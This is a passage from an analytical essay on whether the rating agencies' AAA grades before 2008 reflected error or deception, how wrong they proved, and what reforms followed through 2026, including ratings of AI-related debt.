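Her other example comes from outside the mortgage market. In 2006 Moody's gave Aaa to a new product for betting on the credit of hundreds of companies, and then found a coding error that could have raised the grade by up to four notches. Moody's fixed the error without telling investors and made other changes to the method so that new versions still earned Aaa. By then a committee was choosing the method to get the result it wanted, and Moody's dropped one proposed change because, according to an internal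 document, it "did not help the rating".

Hill says she cannot rule out the cynical view but finds it unlikely, partly because lawyers who worked on these deals told her that agency staff seemed sincere and often demanded better loans. But those lawyers made their living from the same deals, and she was writing in 2010, before either settlement. In a survey she cites, however, 211 of 1,956 investment professionals (about 11%) said they had seen an agency change a grade under pressure from an issuer, underwriter or investor. The survey covered bonds in general and did not establish how often such changes happened.

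### What insiders did with their own money

Private purchases are useful evidence of what people believe because people have little reason to mislead anyone with them. In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Ing-Haw Cheng, Sahil Raina and Wei Xiong (2014) traced the home purchases and sales of about 400 mid-level managers who worked in securitisation, and compared the managers with equity analysts and lawyers who did not specialise in housing. If the managers had foreseen a crash, they should have sold homes or at least put off buying larger ones in 2004 to 2006.

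On average they did neither. Some groups of managers were especially eager to increase their exposure to housing. This is strong evidence that people in the business did not generally expect a national collapse in house prices. It is weaker evidence of what they thought about the grades, because a manager could know that a bond made from loans in inland California was rated too highly and still think a second home on Long Island was a good buy. The sample also came mainly from firms that created or bought securities, rather than from the rating agencies.

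Christopher Foote, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen make a similar argument about firms in *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?* (2012). If insiders had deceived outsiders, the insiders should have fared better. Instead, the banks and lenders closest to the mortgage business suffered some of the largest losses, while several of the most famous winners, such as the hedge fund manager John Paulson, were outsiders.

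But a firm can lose money while its managers do well. Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Holger Spamann calculated in *The Wages of Failure* (2010) that the top five executives at Bear Stearns together took out about $1.4 billion in cash bonuses and share sales from 2000 to 2008, and those at Lehman about $1 billion. The executives also lost a great deal on the shares they kept, so these gains do not prove that they saw the collapse coming. The rating agencies earned fees without buying the bonds, so the banks' losses are little evidence of what the agencies believed.

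Foote and his co-authors also reproduce a set of forecasts that Lehman analysts published in August 2005 for losses on subprime pools.

| House prices | Probability | Expected pool loss |
|---|---|---|
| Rise 11% a year | 15% | 1.4% |
| Rise 8% a year | 15% | 3.2% |
| Growth slows to 5% a year by the end of 2005 | 50% | 5.6% |
| Flat for three years, then rise 5% a year | 15% | 11.1% |
| Fall 5% a year for three years, then rise 5% a year | 5% | 17.1% |

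The analysts understood how badly subprime loans would perform if house prices fell, but they thought a fall was unlikely. This fits the honest-error explanation, which works fairly well for AAA mortgage bonds because a tranche with 20% credit support would survive even the worst scenario in the table.

It works much less well for CDOs. A 17% loss in every pool would wipe out the BBB tranches, along with any AAA tranche made from them. A one-in-20 chance of that is far too high for a AAA grade. So even someone who accepted Lehman's optimistic probabilities should have rejected many of the CDO grades. People at the agencies either failed to connect the mortgage forecasts with the CDOs, as MacKenzie's account of two separate teams suggests, or had reasons not to try.

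### False loan data

The clearest evidence of deception concerns the loans themselves. Suppose a family buys a $200,000 house with a $160,000 mortgage and borrows the other $40,000 through a second mortgage. If the loan file leaves out the second mortgage, investors see a borrower with a 20% stake in the house, when the family has none. The rating model would then underestimate the credit support needed.

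In *Asset Quality Misrepresentation by Financial Intermediaries* (2015), Tomasz Piskorski, Amit Seru and James Witkin compared what sellers told investors about loans with other records of the same loans. They looked for hidden second mortgages and for investment properties that sellers had described as the owner's home. Between 7% and 14% of loans had false information about the borrower's stake in the house, and these loans defaulted about 70% more often than similar ones. The false information seems to have entered mostly late in the chain, as financial firms passed the loans along, so dishonest borrowers cannot account for all of it. Every reputable intermediary in the study sold securities that contained such loans.

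John Griffin and Gonzalo Maturana (2016), in *Who Facilitated Misreporting in Securitized Loans?*, also counted inflated house valuations as a sign of misreporting, and found at least one sign in about 48% of loans. Those loans were about 51% more likely to become seriously delinquent. The 48% is a less certain measure of fraud, because a valuation may look inflated only because the computer estimate it is compared with is poor. But the link with later delinquency suggests that the signs reflected real problems with the loans.

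Banks also knowingly bought loans that had failed their own checks. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission obtained results from Clayton Holdings, a firm that tested samples of loans for banks. From January 2006 to June 2007, 28% of the loans Clayton tested did not meet the lender's guidelines and had no compensating strengths, and the banks accepted 39% of those anyway. Investors generally did not learn about these exceptions. Clayton's former president, Keith Johnson, testified that he had offered such data to the rating agencies and that none had accepted it.

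At least one CDO also involved an investor who wanted the bonds to fail. Paulson's hedge fund helped choose the mortgage bonds behind Abacus 2007-AC1, a synthetic CDO that Goldman Sachs sold in April 2007, and then bet against them. In its marketing materials, Goldman said that an independent manager had selected the bonds, and it left out the fund's role. In July 2010 Goldman paid $550 million to settle the SEC's fraud suit. It acknowledged that the omission was a mistake but did not admit the SEC's allegations. The fund was one of Varma's foxes, though it was profiting from a collapse it expected and had not planned the wider crisis.

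### Many deceptions and no master plan

Somebody knowingly deceived an evaluator by removing second mortgages from loan files that the rating models relied on, so in that sense the premise that nobody schemed is false. The evidence for this is about as good as such evidence gets, because it covers a very large number of loans rather than a few emails. Evidence of knowing deception is also strong for Moody's unpublished standard and for S&P's last months of CDO ratings, though neither firm admitted fraud. For the AAA grades of 2004 to 2006 in general, there is much weaker evidence that anyone at the agencies knew they were false. Motivated reasoning fits those years best. Blind selection among lenders and a sincere belief in house prices made it easier.

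There is also good evidence that nobody planned the crisis as a whole, although this can't be proved. Investigators with subpoena powers searched the firms' records for years and found people pursuing fees, market share and bonuses. The people who falsified loan files wanted to sell loans, and a national collapse would have ruined their business. The managers in Cheng, Raina and Xiong's study were buying houses, and banks such as Citigroup and Merrill Lynch kept tens of billions of dollars of the CDOs that later caused them heavy losses.

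It is harder to say how much of the harm depended on the lies. Honest data would have exposed some bad loans and probably reduced the losses. But the default models also failed because lenders had stopped collecting soft information, so even honest loan files would have lacked it. The CDO models assumed far too little correlation, even with accurate inputs. These errors were large enough to produce many bad AAA ratings even if no data had been falsified.

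## 2009 to 2018: how wrong the grades were and how much they mattered

How wrong the Aaa grades were depends on which securities are counted, and on whether the measure is downgrades or missed payments. By mid-2009 Moody's had downgraded about 80% of the Aaa mortgage bonds issued in 2006, and many people concluded that the original grades had been worthless. A downgrade only revises a forecast, but the staff of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission also counted impairments, meaning missed payments. By 2010 just under 10% of the 2006 Aaa mortgage tranches were impaired, compared with more than 80% of the Aaa CDO tranches from the same year.

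### The case for the mortgage grades

In *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008*, the economists Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig argue that most AAA mortgage bonds turned out fairly well. According to a 2018 digest from the National Bureau of Economic Research, *Evaluating the Role of Credit Ratings in the 2008 Crisis*, they collected the records of 8,615 deals that private firms issued between 1987 and 2008, worth about $5.8 trillion, and left out bonds guaranteed by a government agency. They followed the payments on each bond to the end of 2013 and compared its losses with its original grade, giving larger bonds more weight.

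AAA mortgage bonds, which made up almost 87% of all the mortgage bonds, lost 2.3% on average. Subprime AAA bonds lost only 0.42%, and about three-quarters of AAA securities had practically no losses. Bonds of all grades together lost less than $350 billion, or about 6.5% of their pre-crisis value. Ospina and Uhlig call the misrating of AAA securities modest, and they doubt that wrong grades on mortgage bonds did much to cause the crisis.

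Their figures imply that the AAA holders lost about $116 billion on $5 trillion of bonds. That leaves up to $234 billion of losses, or about 31%, on the other $750 billion or so of bonds. On the whole, the lower tranches absorbed losses ahead of the AAA bonds, as they were designed to.

The statistician Andrew Gelman had used AAA subprime bonds in print as an example of false certainty. In his blog post *The AAA tranche of subprime science, revisited*, he accepted that the example was mistaken if Ospina and Uhlig are right.

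AAA mortgage bonds backed by the riskiest borrowers did best, probably because they had more credit support. *Collateral Damage* (Cordell, Huang and Williams, 2012) puts the average support behind AAA bonds at 23% for subprime deals and only 6% for prime and Alt-A deals. The agencies expected trouble from subprime borrowers and demanded almost four times as much protection. Their worst mistakes with AAA mortgage bonds were probably on loans to people with better credit, where they had required little protection.

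Ospina and Uhlig are much more critical of the lower grades. They judge that a large share of the bonds rated A or below had inflated grades, and bonds rated below investment grade lost more than half of their value. As they note, these bonds were a small part of the market, but many CDOs were made mainly of BBB bonds, so mistakes in grading them spread widely.

### What one crash can prove about a probability

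An average loss of 2.3% is about 1,400 times Moody's five-year benchmark for Aaa and higher than the benchmark for Baa3, the lowest investment grade. Even the subprime figure of 0.42% is about 260 times the Aaa benchmark. Many of these bonds had been outstanding for more than five years, so the comparison is a little unfair, but a few extra years can't explain a gap that wide.

However, a forecaster who gives an event a one in 1,000 chance is not proved wrong when it happens once. If 10% of a large group of unrelated AAA bonds missed payments, bad luck could not explain it. But one fall in national house prices hit all the mortgage bonds together, so thousands of them provide little more evidence that the ratings were wrong than a single bond would.

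One way around this is to ask how unlikely the crash must have been for the grade to be right. This calculation assumes, for simplicity, that AAA securities lose money only in a national housing crash, and that they then lose as much as they did after 2007. The expected loss is the chance of a crash multiplied by that loss. For each security, the table gives the chance of a crash in any five-year period at which the expected loss would equal the Aaa benchmark, and the expected loss if the true chance was 1%. The CDO losses are estimates by Cordell and colleagues.

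| AAA security | Average loss | Chance of a crash that would justify Aaa | Expected loss if the chance was 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subprime mortgage bonds | 0.42% | 1 in 260 | 0.0042% |
| All mortgage bonds | 2.3% | 1 in 1,400 | 0.023% |
| Senior AAA tranches of CDOs | 55% | 1 in 34,000 | 0.55% |
| Junior AAA tranches of CDOs | 80% | 1 in 50,000 | 0.80% |

A chance of one in 260 means one crash in about 1,300 years, which already sounds very optimistic. For the senior CDO tranches, the figure is one crash in 170,000 years.

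The last column, which assumes a crash had a 1% chance, is more favorable to the agencies. Subprime AAA bonds would miss Moody's published target but meet the looser limit of about 0.0052% that it adopted privately for CDOs. The average AAA mortgage bond would deserve Aa2, two notches lower, and senior AAA tranches of CDOs would deserve Baa1, seven notches lower. The average mistake on mortgage bonds could therefore reasonably be called "modest", provided that a crash was about a one-in-100 event. Lehman's analysts had given a 5% chance to a milder fall in prices than the one that occurred. If the actual crash had a 5% chance, even the subprime AAA bonds would deserve a rating below Aa1.

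Averages also obscure how much the securities that lost money fell. If the quarter of AAA mortgage securities that lost money made up a quarter of the total by value, they lost an average of about 9%. Assuming a 1% chance of a crash, they should have been rated somewhere between Aa1 and A2. Investors could not easily tell in advance which bonds would lose money, because all of them had the same AAA rating.

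### The losses on CDOs

Ospina and Uhlig's data cover mortgage bonds but not the CDOs that banks made from them. Cordell and colleagues, at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, studied those CDOs. Nobody had drawn up a proper list of the deals in the market that collapsed, so they compiled one. They identified 727 deals from 1999 to 2007, worth $641 billion, and estimated that investors would lose $420 billion of principal, or 65%.

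By March 2011, 213 of the deals had paid off or gone into liquidation, with losses of $161 billion on an original $208 billion. For the other 514 deals, Cordell, Huang and Williams estimated the value of each remaining asset, assumed that each CDO sold everything at once, and used a standard industry program to distribute the money among the tranches. This added $258 billion in estimated losses. That estimate depends on their valuations, but 71% of the $420 billion total had already been lost, so a different method could not change the result much.

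The losses were much higher on later deals. Deals issued from 1999 to 2003 had losses of between 20% and 29%, compared with 84% for those issued in 2007. Tranches rated below AAA lost more than 90% on average. The choice of agencies made little difference for AAA tranches, as those rated by all three did about as badly as those rated only by Moody's and S&P.

Forecasts made during the collapse repeatedly underestimated losses. In August 2007, UBS forecast losses of about 1% on senior AAA tranches. By early 2008, its forecast was 43% for the senior AAA tranches of CDOs of lower-rated mortgage bonds issued in 2006 and 2007. Cordell and colleagues later put losses on those tranches at more than 70%.

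Losses on CDOs came to $420 billion, while losses on the whole mortgage bond market were less than $350 billion. The CDO total is larger because it includes many losses more than once. When a mortgage bond inside a CDO fails, the loss appears once on the bond and again on the CDO. If another CDO owns a tranche of the first, the loss appears a third time. Banks put between 58% and 74% of CDO tranches rated BBB to AA into other CDOs, mostly because few outside investors wanted them. Swaps multiplied the losses further, though each swap also paid the party on the other side. Banks turned $64 billion of BBB subprime bonds into $140 billion of CDO assets in this way, and used about 5,500 such bonds nearly 37,000 times. The CDOs also held some assets unrelated to home loans. Adding the two totals would therefore exaggerate the damage, but the CDO total better shows how wrong a AAA grade could be.

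### How the rescue affected the final count

All these results include the effects of the government's response. The Federal Reserve cut its main interest rate from 5.25% in the summer of 2007 to almost zero by the end of 2008. A $200,000 subprime loan that reset to six percentage points above LIBOR would cost the borrower $22,000 a year in interest with LIBOR at 5%, but $14,000 with LIBOR at 1%. Some borrowers who would have defaulted at the higher figure could manage the lower one. The government also took over Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which kept money available for house purchases, and encouraged lenders to ease the terms of troubled loans.

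A reader who replied to *The AAA tranche of subprime science, revisited* pointed out that losses move up through the tranches, and that the recovery happened to arrive before they had got far into the AAA tranche. In 2009 nobody knew that the losses would stop there. Another reader remarked that the same bonds looked good in 2007, bad in 2009 and good again in 2013.

But the rescue also responded to a panic, and the panic made the losses worse by cutting off credit, putting people out of work and pushing house prices down further. With neither the panic nor the rescue, AAA mortgage bonds might have lost more or less than 2.3%, and there's no good way to find out which. The figure measures the bonds' actual losses, and doesn't reliably show how close they came to much larger ones.

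Because of refinancing, the final count also understates the strain on investors in 2008. Suppose a household takes out a $200,000 loan in 2003, replaces it with another of the same size in 2005 and then defaults, costing investors $80,000. The loss is 20% of the $400,000 lent in total. But the second loan paid off the first, so the loss is 40% of the debt that investors still hold in 2008. Ospina and Uhlig are right to count both loans when they test the grades, because both pools had grades.

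Most importantly, banks could not wait until 2013 to see what their bonds would pay. The bank in the earlier example, with $30 of assets for every dollar of capital, became insolvent once prices fell by 3.3%, regardless of what its bonds later paid.

### Did generous grades lead to more lending?

Grades and lending standards both got worse in the subprime market, which makes it hard to tell whether one caused the other. Commercial mortgage bonds, which are backed by loans on offices, shops, hotels, apartment blocks and industrial buildings, offer a cleaner test. Nearly all their buyers were professionals. By 2007 insurers held about half of these bonds and mutual funds another quarter.

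*CMBS Subordination, Ratings Inflation, and Regulatory-Capital Arbitrage* (Stanton and Wallace, 2012) examined 51,677 commercial mortgages in 516 deals. The average loan was between 65% and 70% of the property's value in every year from 1995 to 2008. Property income covered the loan payments at least as well in 2005 as in 2000. Yet the rating agencies kept lowering the credit support they required. By 2006 a tranche could get a AAA rating with 12.4% support and a BBB rating with 4.6%.

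Stanton and Wallace tested the innocent explanation that the agencies had been too cautious at first and were learning from experience. They simulated 5,000 possible futures for interest rates and property prices, using the risk that lenders seemed to assume when they set interest rates on the loans. In the median case, a pool lost 7% of its value over ten years, and a quarter of the simulated losses were above 10.5%. A BBB tranche from 2006 would therefore have lost money more often than not. The model's default rates also agreed well with the historical record, in which about 20% of the commercial mortgages that large insurers held between 1972 and 1996 had defaulted. If the 2005 deals had kept the support levels of 2000, the senior bonds in most of them would have lost nothing.

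So the agencies loosened their standards even where lenders had not become careless and fraud was not a serious problem. In *What Is Subordination About?*, Xudong An and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the same market. They found only a very weak relation between credit risk and credit support, and suggested that the balance of power among issuers, agencies and investors also affected the level of support.

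Stanton and Wallace think the 2001 capital rule was an important cause. When it took effect in January 2002, it cut the capital a bank needed for $100 of AAA or AA commercial mortgage bonds from $8 to $1.60. Yields on these bonds then fell relative to yields on corporate bonds of the same grade. Yields on BBB bonds, which got no such relief, did not fall comparably. Agencies also became more likely to upgrade commercial mortgage bonds than residential ones to AA or AAA.

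The timing only partly fits, because credit support had been falling since 1997. Stanton and Wallace also treat residential bonds as unaffected by the new rule, but it rewarded AAA grades on those too, so their comparison of upgrades isolates the rule's effect less well than they suggest. They have since become more careful about how much the grades explain. In *CMBS Subordination, Ratings Inflation, and the Crisis of 2007-2009*, Stanton and Wallace (2010) wrote that falling credit support was the primary cause of the collapse in commercial mortgage bonds. In the summary of the journal version, Stanton and Wallace (2018) write instead that little else changed in the market.

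The commercial mortgage market also counts against the simplest version of the story, in which easy grades alone make lenders careless. Grades there were generous for years, but the loans stayed much the same by the usual measures. Perhaps professional buyers watched a few hundred large loans more closely than anyone could watch thousands of small ones. The usual measures may also have missed the damage. If cheap credit pushed up the price of office buildings, a loan could remain at 68% of the building's value while becoming more dangerous. The extra interest that commercial borrowers paid over Treasury bonds did fall, from 2.37 percentage points in 2000 to 1.36 in 2005, as one would expect if high grades had made their loans cheaper to fund.

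For subprime loans, the best evidence that the grades mattered is who bought the bonds. Cordell and colleagues found that CDOs had bought about nine-tenths of BBB subprime bonds since 2002, well before the peak of the boom, and that their demand depended on the AAA grades of their own tranches. Subprime lending nearly stopped when CDO buyers disappeared in 2007, but defaults were soaring by then and would have deterred other buyers too.

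The effect on the price of a mortgage may have been small, however. In the commission staff's example, BBB bonds make up 3% of a pool. If their buyers had demanded another five percentage points of yield, a very large increase, the cost of funding the whole pool would have risen by 0.15 points. If the agencies had also cut the AAA slice from 80% to 70%, and the bonds that lost their AAA grade had paid one point more, the cost would have risen by another 0.10 points. Together, these increases would have added $500 a year to the cost of a $200,000 mortgage, and many borrowers who expected their house to gain $15,000 a year would have paid it. The effect on a lender would have been larger, at $2.5 million a year on a $1 billion pool.

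If stricter grades would have restrained subprime lending, they would probably have done so mainly by bringing back the earlier, more careful BBB buyers. Nobody has measured how much lending that would have stopped. Lenders and borrowers who were sure house prices would rise had their own reasons to continue.

### Did buyers see through the grades?

A misleading grade should do less harm if buyers know it is misleading, and there is some evidence that they did. Cordell, Huang and Williams studied 1,840 AAA tranches of CDOs and found that those paying a higher margin over the benchmark interest rate later lost more, even after allowing for credit support, year of issue and the assets in the pool. Buyers had evidently demanded extra interest for some of the riskier deals.

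Buyers of these AAA CDO tranches demanded an average margin of only 0.44 percentage points a year. If a crash would wipe out 55% of an investment, that margin covers the expected loss only if the chance of a crash is below 0.8% a year, or about 4% over five years. That limit is far higher than the chance of about one in 34,000 that the AAA grade required. But part of the margin compensated buyers for the difficulty of selling the tranches, so they probably thought a crash was less likely than 4%. They treated AAA CDOs as slightly risky, when a 1% chance of a crash would have made the tranches no better than Baa1.

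A few buyers seem to have relied entirely on the grade. Ten of the deals reported no information about individual assets, and these did significantly worse than the others. The information existed for most deals, and Cordell and colleagues point out that anyone with the right data service could trace almost every security back to its mortgages. But this took them a great deal of work, and few buyers would have attempted it for an extra 0.44%.

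The banks that created CDOs were in the best position to know how risky they were. After allowing for differences between deals, the four banks with the worst-performing CDOs were Morgan Stanley, Citigroup, Bear Stearns and UBS. All four took substantial losses on CDOs themselves, often because they held the senior tranches of their own deals. Merrill Lynch doesn't fit this pattern, since it lost heavily on CDOs that were no worse than average. Still, the pattern suggests that the banks that made the worst CDOs had too much confidence in them.

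In the commercial mortgage market, buyers may have understood that the grades were too generous and wanted them anyway. The fall in credit support was public, and professional investors still paid higher prices for AAA bonds. Stanton and Wallace estimate that in 2007 the grade saved banks about $3 billion of capital and insurers about $4.3 billion, compared with holding the same amount of commercial mortgages directly. A buyer paying for capital relief has no reason to complain that the grade is too generous. Partnoy had predicted something close to this in 1999.

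### What better grades would have changed

Stricter ratings could not have helped families repay loans they already had. More credit support for AAA mortgage bonds would have moved some losses from one group of investors to another, and perhaps slowed the supply of new loans. Since these bonds lost only 2.3% on average, the direct gain would have been limited.

For CDOs, a correct grade would have mattered far more, mostly by preventing the deals. A CDO made a profit only by turning cheap bonds into AAA ones, so few of the tranches would have sold at BBB or BB. If banks had still bought them, holding the right amount of capital would not have covered the losses. The 1,840 AAA tranches averaged $251 million each, or about $460 billion in all. Under the 2001 rule, a bank needed roughly $7 billion of capital to hold that much AAA debt, and would have needed $37 billion at BBB or $74 billion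 at BB. The tranches lost around $250 billion, so even the BB requirement would have covered less than a third of the losses.

Without those CDOs, the owners of the $64 billion of BBB subprime bonds would still have lost most of their money. But they would have known that they held BBB bonds, and the losses would not have more than doubled by the time they reached Citigroup, UBS and AIG. The agencies could have achieved much of this by refusing AAA ratings to the 472 CDOs in Cordell and colleagues' data that banks had built mainly from BBB bonds, without regrading any mortgage bonds.

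## 2010 to 2026: what was repaired after the collapse

The collapse corrected prices without help from lawmakers. Investors who had lost most of their money on CDOs of mortgage bonds stopped buying them, and the business ended. But the incentives behind the grades would remain unless Congress or the regulators intervened, because an issuer could still choose its rating agency, pay it and profit from a better grade.

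### What the Dodd-Frank Act changed

Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, its main response to the crisis, in July 2010. The act required every federal agency to remove credit ratings from its rules and use some other standard of creditworthiness.

This made the most difference to bank capital. In 2013 bank regulators replaced the ratings in their securitisation rule with a formula that uses the capital charge on the underlying loans, the tranche's position in the order of losses and the share of loans in arrears. If the loans in the commission staff's example carry the standard 8% charge, a bank still needs only $1.60 of capital for every $100 it holds of the AAA mortgage tranche, as it did under the 2001 rule. But it now needs $100 instead of $8 for the BBB tranche, which absorbs losses between 2% and 5% and so lies entirely within the first 8% of losses. A CDO made of such tranches carries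 the same charge, so no bank would hold even its safest slice, which requires $100 of capital for every $100 whatever its rating.

Ratings kept their force elsewhere. The act did not bind state insurance regulators, who still set capital by letter grade. Even the Federal Reserve used grades in 2020 when it decided which debts to support during the pandemic, as Griffin and Nickerson (2020) point out in *Are CLO Collateral and Tranche Ratings Disconnected?*

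The act also set up an Office of Credit Ratings inside the SEC to examine each recognised agency every year, but kept the 2006 ban on regulating rating methods. Bradshaw concluded in 2020 that the office neither deterred misconduct nor enforced the rules.

Dodd-Frank's attempt to make agencies liable for their ratings failed within days. The act repealed Rule 436(g), which had shielded the agencies from liability as experts, and they responded by refusing to let issuers print ratings in offering documents. SEC rules required those ratings in public offerings of asset-backed securities, so new offerings stalled. The SEC's staff then let Ford's finance company leave the ratings out, and later that year extended the permission indefinitely. Bradshaw describes the act's liability changes as "almost immediately neutered", which is a fair description of this repeal.

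### The board that would have chosen the agency

Senator Al Franken proposed that a board under the SEC, with investors in the majority, replace the issuer in choosing which agency gave each new structured security its initial rating. The issuer would still pay and could also hire other agencies. The Senate approved the proposal by 64 votes to 35 in May 2010, but the final act required a study first. The SEC's staff reported in December 2012 and the SEC held a public discussion in 2013, but it never created the board.

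Assignment would have dealt with ratings shopping fairly well. In the earlier example, limiting the issuer to one agency cut a bad pool's chance of a pass from 40% to 16%. An agency would also have had less to gain from pleasing a particular bank. But the board could not have corrected an error that every agency shared, such as the low correlations in the CDO models. It would also have needed a way to decide which agencies deserved more work, because random assignment doesn't reward accuracy. A reward based on past performance takes years to work because highly rated bonds so rarely default, and in 2005 nearly every agency's record on mortgage bonds looked excellent.

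The European Union's written rules went further, though they also kept "issuer pays". In 2011 the EU gave a single authority direct supervision of the agencies. In 2013 it required ratings from two agencies on structured securities, made issuers of repackaged ones change agencies periodically, and let investors sue agencies for serious breaches of the rules.

Rating agencies could go back to charging investors instead of issuers, but a grade is easy to pass on, and an investor who can get it free will not pay. An insurer or bank whose required capital depends on a grade may also want a generous one as much as the issuer does. The market for commercial mortgage bonds suggested this before 2008, and insurers have since provided a better test.

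### How S&P won back a market

*Reputation and Competition in the Credit Ratings Market* (Baghai and Becker, 2016) describes an accident in 2011 that showed what an agency might do to recover lost business. In December 2010 S&P changed how it calculated whether a property's income covered its loan payments, a key figure for "fusion" deals, which mix large and small commercial mortgages. But its reports to investors kept showing the figure from the old method. After investors asked questions in July 2011, S&P found the inconsistency and withdrew its preliminary ratings from a deal that was about to close. The deal collapsed, and S&P got no fusion business for more than a year.

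In 2012 S&P published new criteria. Baghai and Becker compared its later grades with the grades Moody's and Fitch gave the same tranches. S&P's grades were no higher before the incident, but afterwards they were 0.1 to 0.3 notches higher on average. The gap was wider for large deals and for the banks that issued most often. S&P did not become more lenient on other kinds of commercial mortgage deal, where it had not lost its business. *Reputations and credit ratings* (2020), the published version of their study, reports that S&P partly recovered its share of deals.

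A gap of 0.3 notches is far smaller than the errors on CDOs. The comparison is still persuasive because S&P had the same rivals and much the same staff throughout, and only its need for business had changed. S&P had lost business after withdrawing ratings, not after giving bad ones, and it regained some by being more lenient. In 2015 it paid more than $58 million to settle SEC charges over its conduct and accepted a one-year ban from rating fusion deals, so Bradshaw's view of SEC enforcement looks too bleak.

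### Company loans in the pandemic

A collateralised loan obligation (CLO) is a CDO made of loans to companies, most of them rated around B. In 2020 Covid-19 hit many of those companies at once. Between March and August, S&P and Moody's downgraded about a quarter of the loans in CLOs by value but only about 2% of the CLO tranches. Griffin and Nickerson examined 1,185 CLOs, with $591 billion of tranches, to find out why.

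Trades by the CLOs' managers were part of the answer. S&P's model gives a three-year loan a lower chance of default than a six-year loan with the same grade. A manager who replaces the six-year loan with the three-year one therefore improves the CLO's result, although the money will probably go into another loan three years later. Managers also sold low-graded loans and bought higher-graded ones, often accepting less face value or less interest.

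Even after these trades, 8% of AAA tranches failed the break-even test that S&P had also used for mortgage CDOs. Other assumptions produce more failures.

| Case | AAA tranches that fail S&P's test |
|---|---|
| As reported in August 2020 | 8% |
| Without the move to shorter loans | 12.5% |
| Under S&P's criteria from before 2019 | 13.4% |
| Without the sale of riskier loans | 17.25% |

S&P had not downgraded any AAA tranche or even put one on watch. Griffin and Nickerson could not say whether the agencies were protecting their business or had sound reasons that the researchers' models left out. Both researchers do paid consulting on credit ratings, so they have a financial interest in the subject.

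The AAA tranches did not default during the pandemic, which suggests S&P was right to be patient. But the government and the Federal Reserve had supported borrowers on a huge scale, so the outcome is weak evidence of how the tranches would have done without that help.

The economist Ike Brannon writes in a RealClearMarkets opinion article, *Pay More Attention to Ratings Agencies In the Good Times*, that the agencies have improved "by most accounts" since the crisis and have made no comparable mistake. He gives no figures, but *Market Knows Best*, by Drexler and Polacek (2026) of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, provides some. Among bonds that American life insurers bought between 2020 and 2024, those with a public investment-grade rating defaulted at a rate of only 0.09% a year, and default rates rose as public grades fell. Public grades are therefore still informative, at least for the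 fairly ordinary bonds that insurers mostly buy. Privately rated bonds in the same data did much worse.

### Private grades for life insurers

Only the issuer or a few investors see a private letter rating, but it counts towards an insurer's capital requirement just as a public rating does. A reform in 2021 made these ratings more valuable. Until then, an insurer needed $390,000 of capital for a $100 million holding of bonds with any rating from AAA to A−, so it had good reason to buy the riskiest bonds in that range. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which coordinates the state regulators, replaced 6 broad classes of bond with 20 narrow ones. The same holding now needs $160,000 if it is rated AAA and $1.02 million if it is rated A−.

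The new schedule fits risk much better if the grades are right, but it also makes each notch worth more. Gschossmann, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Giving Life to Private (Rated) Credit*, found that the insurers hit hardest by the reform bought more privately rated bonds, especially if they were short of capital. These insurers did not similarly increase their purchases of privately sold bonds with public grades, so a taste for hard-to-sell assets does not explain the change. When the same company issued bonds with private grades and bonds with public grades in the same quarter, the privately rated ones carried a capital charge 1.9 percentage points lower. Correcting for this removes about half of the apparent fall in the riskiness of insurers' portfolios.

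Drexler and Polacek found that privately rated investment-grade bonds defaulted at 0.43% a year, more than four times the rate for publicly rated ones. They stress that investors in their data were paying for these ratings. This seriously weakens the case that an "investor pays" model would cure ratings inflation, though the test is imperfect because agencies in this market also take fees from issuers.

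Buyers seem to have recognized the extra risk, since privately rated bonds paid 1.26 percentage points more than similar publicly rated bonds with the same grade. Part of that extra yield compensated buyers for holding bonds that are hard to sell, but once Drexler and Polacek accounted for the yield, a private rating no longer predicted more defaults. Buyers had priced the risk about right, but the capital rules did not reflect it, which makes this a nearly pure example of what Partnoy calls a regulatory license.

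The size of the problem is disputed. According to Institutional Investor, a study by Xuelin Li and colleagues at Columbia Business School found that privately rated bonds were twice as likely as publicly rated ones with the same grade to suffer a lasting loss in value in insurers' accounts, yet were downgraded less often. Insurers' holdings of these bonds had grown from $46 billion to $481 billion, and the study estimated that more accurate grades would require insurers to hold up to $4.5 billion more capital.

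Kroll Bond Rating Agency (KBRA), which sells private ratings, published a rebuttal by Cox, Giacone and Halverstadt (2026). They object that an accounting loss is not a default, that the strongest results concern speculative bonds, which are about a tenth of the market, and that $4 billion is only about 0.5% of the industry's capital. That small share of capital makes a repeat of 2008 from this source alone look unlikely. The objection about accounting losses carries less weight against Drexler and Polacek, who counted bonds at or near default. But they found the gap among investment-grade bonds and none among speculative ones, almost the reverse of what KBRA takes from the Columbia study. Their data include only 64 defaults among privately rated bonds, too few to be confident about which grades have inflated ratings.

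Regulators have struggled to act on any of this. In a paper on 109 securities that had moved to private ratings, the NAIC found that the new ratings averaged 2.74 notches higher than its own analysts' assessments. The gap was 3.01 notches at small agencies and 1.9 at large ones, according to The DESK's *Rules & Ratings*. The NAIC withdrew the paper in May 2025 amid a dispute among the agencies. It had voted to let its analysts challenge ratings from January 2026, but according to KBRA's *Private Credit*, the start has been delayed.

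### Grading the AI boom

The agencies' newest test is the debt that pays for artificial intelligence. GlobalCapital's *Rating agencies vs AI*, an opinion article from September 2026, mentions a deal with AAA grades backed by a single data centre in Illinois. Because such a deal is not diversified, its safety depends on the tenant, the building and the credit support. S&P rated the vehicle that financed Meta's Hyperion data centre in Louisiana A+. The Information reports that S&P's analysts considered the project itself quite risky and relied on Meta's backing, which included a promise to cover a fall in the site's value if Meta left early.

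Grades on different companies can also depend on the same few customers. When Moody's gave SpaceX an investment grade in June 2026, it cited computing deals with Anthropic and Google worth $75 billion, according to Euronews (2026). OpenAI accounts for about half of Oracle's $638 billion of contracts. An investor who lends to SpaceX, Oracle and several data centres may therefore be less diversified than the list of names suggests, much as CDO buyers were. S&P did recognise the risk in Oracle's case, calling OpenAI a "key credit risk" and cutting Oracle to BBB−, the lowest investment grade, according to The Decoder's *S&P Global sees OpenAI as a "key credit risk" for Oracle*.

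In September 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs were lobbying the rating agencies to give OpenAI and Anthropic investment-grade ratings once their shares were listed. Banks routinely argue their clients' case, and nothing in the reports suggests that an agency agreed to bend its criteria. According to GlobalCapital, the situation strongly resembles the years before 2008, with the important difference that thousands of commentators have already pointed out the risks.

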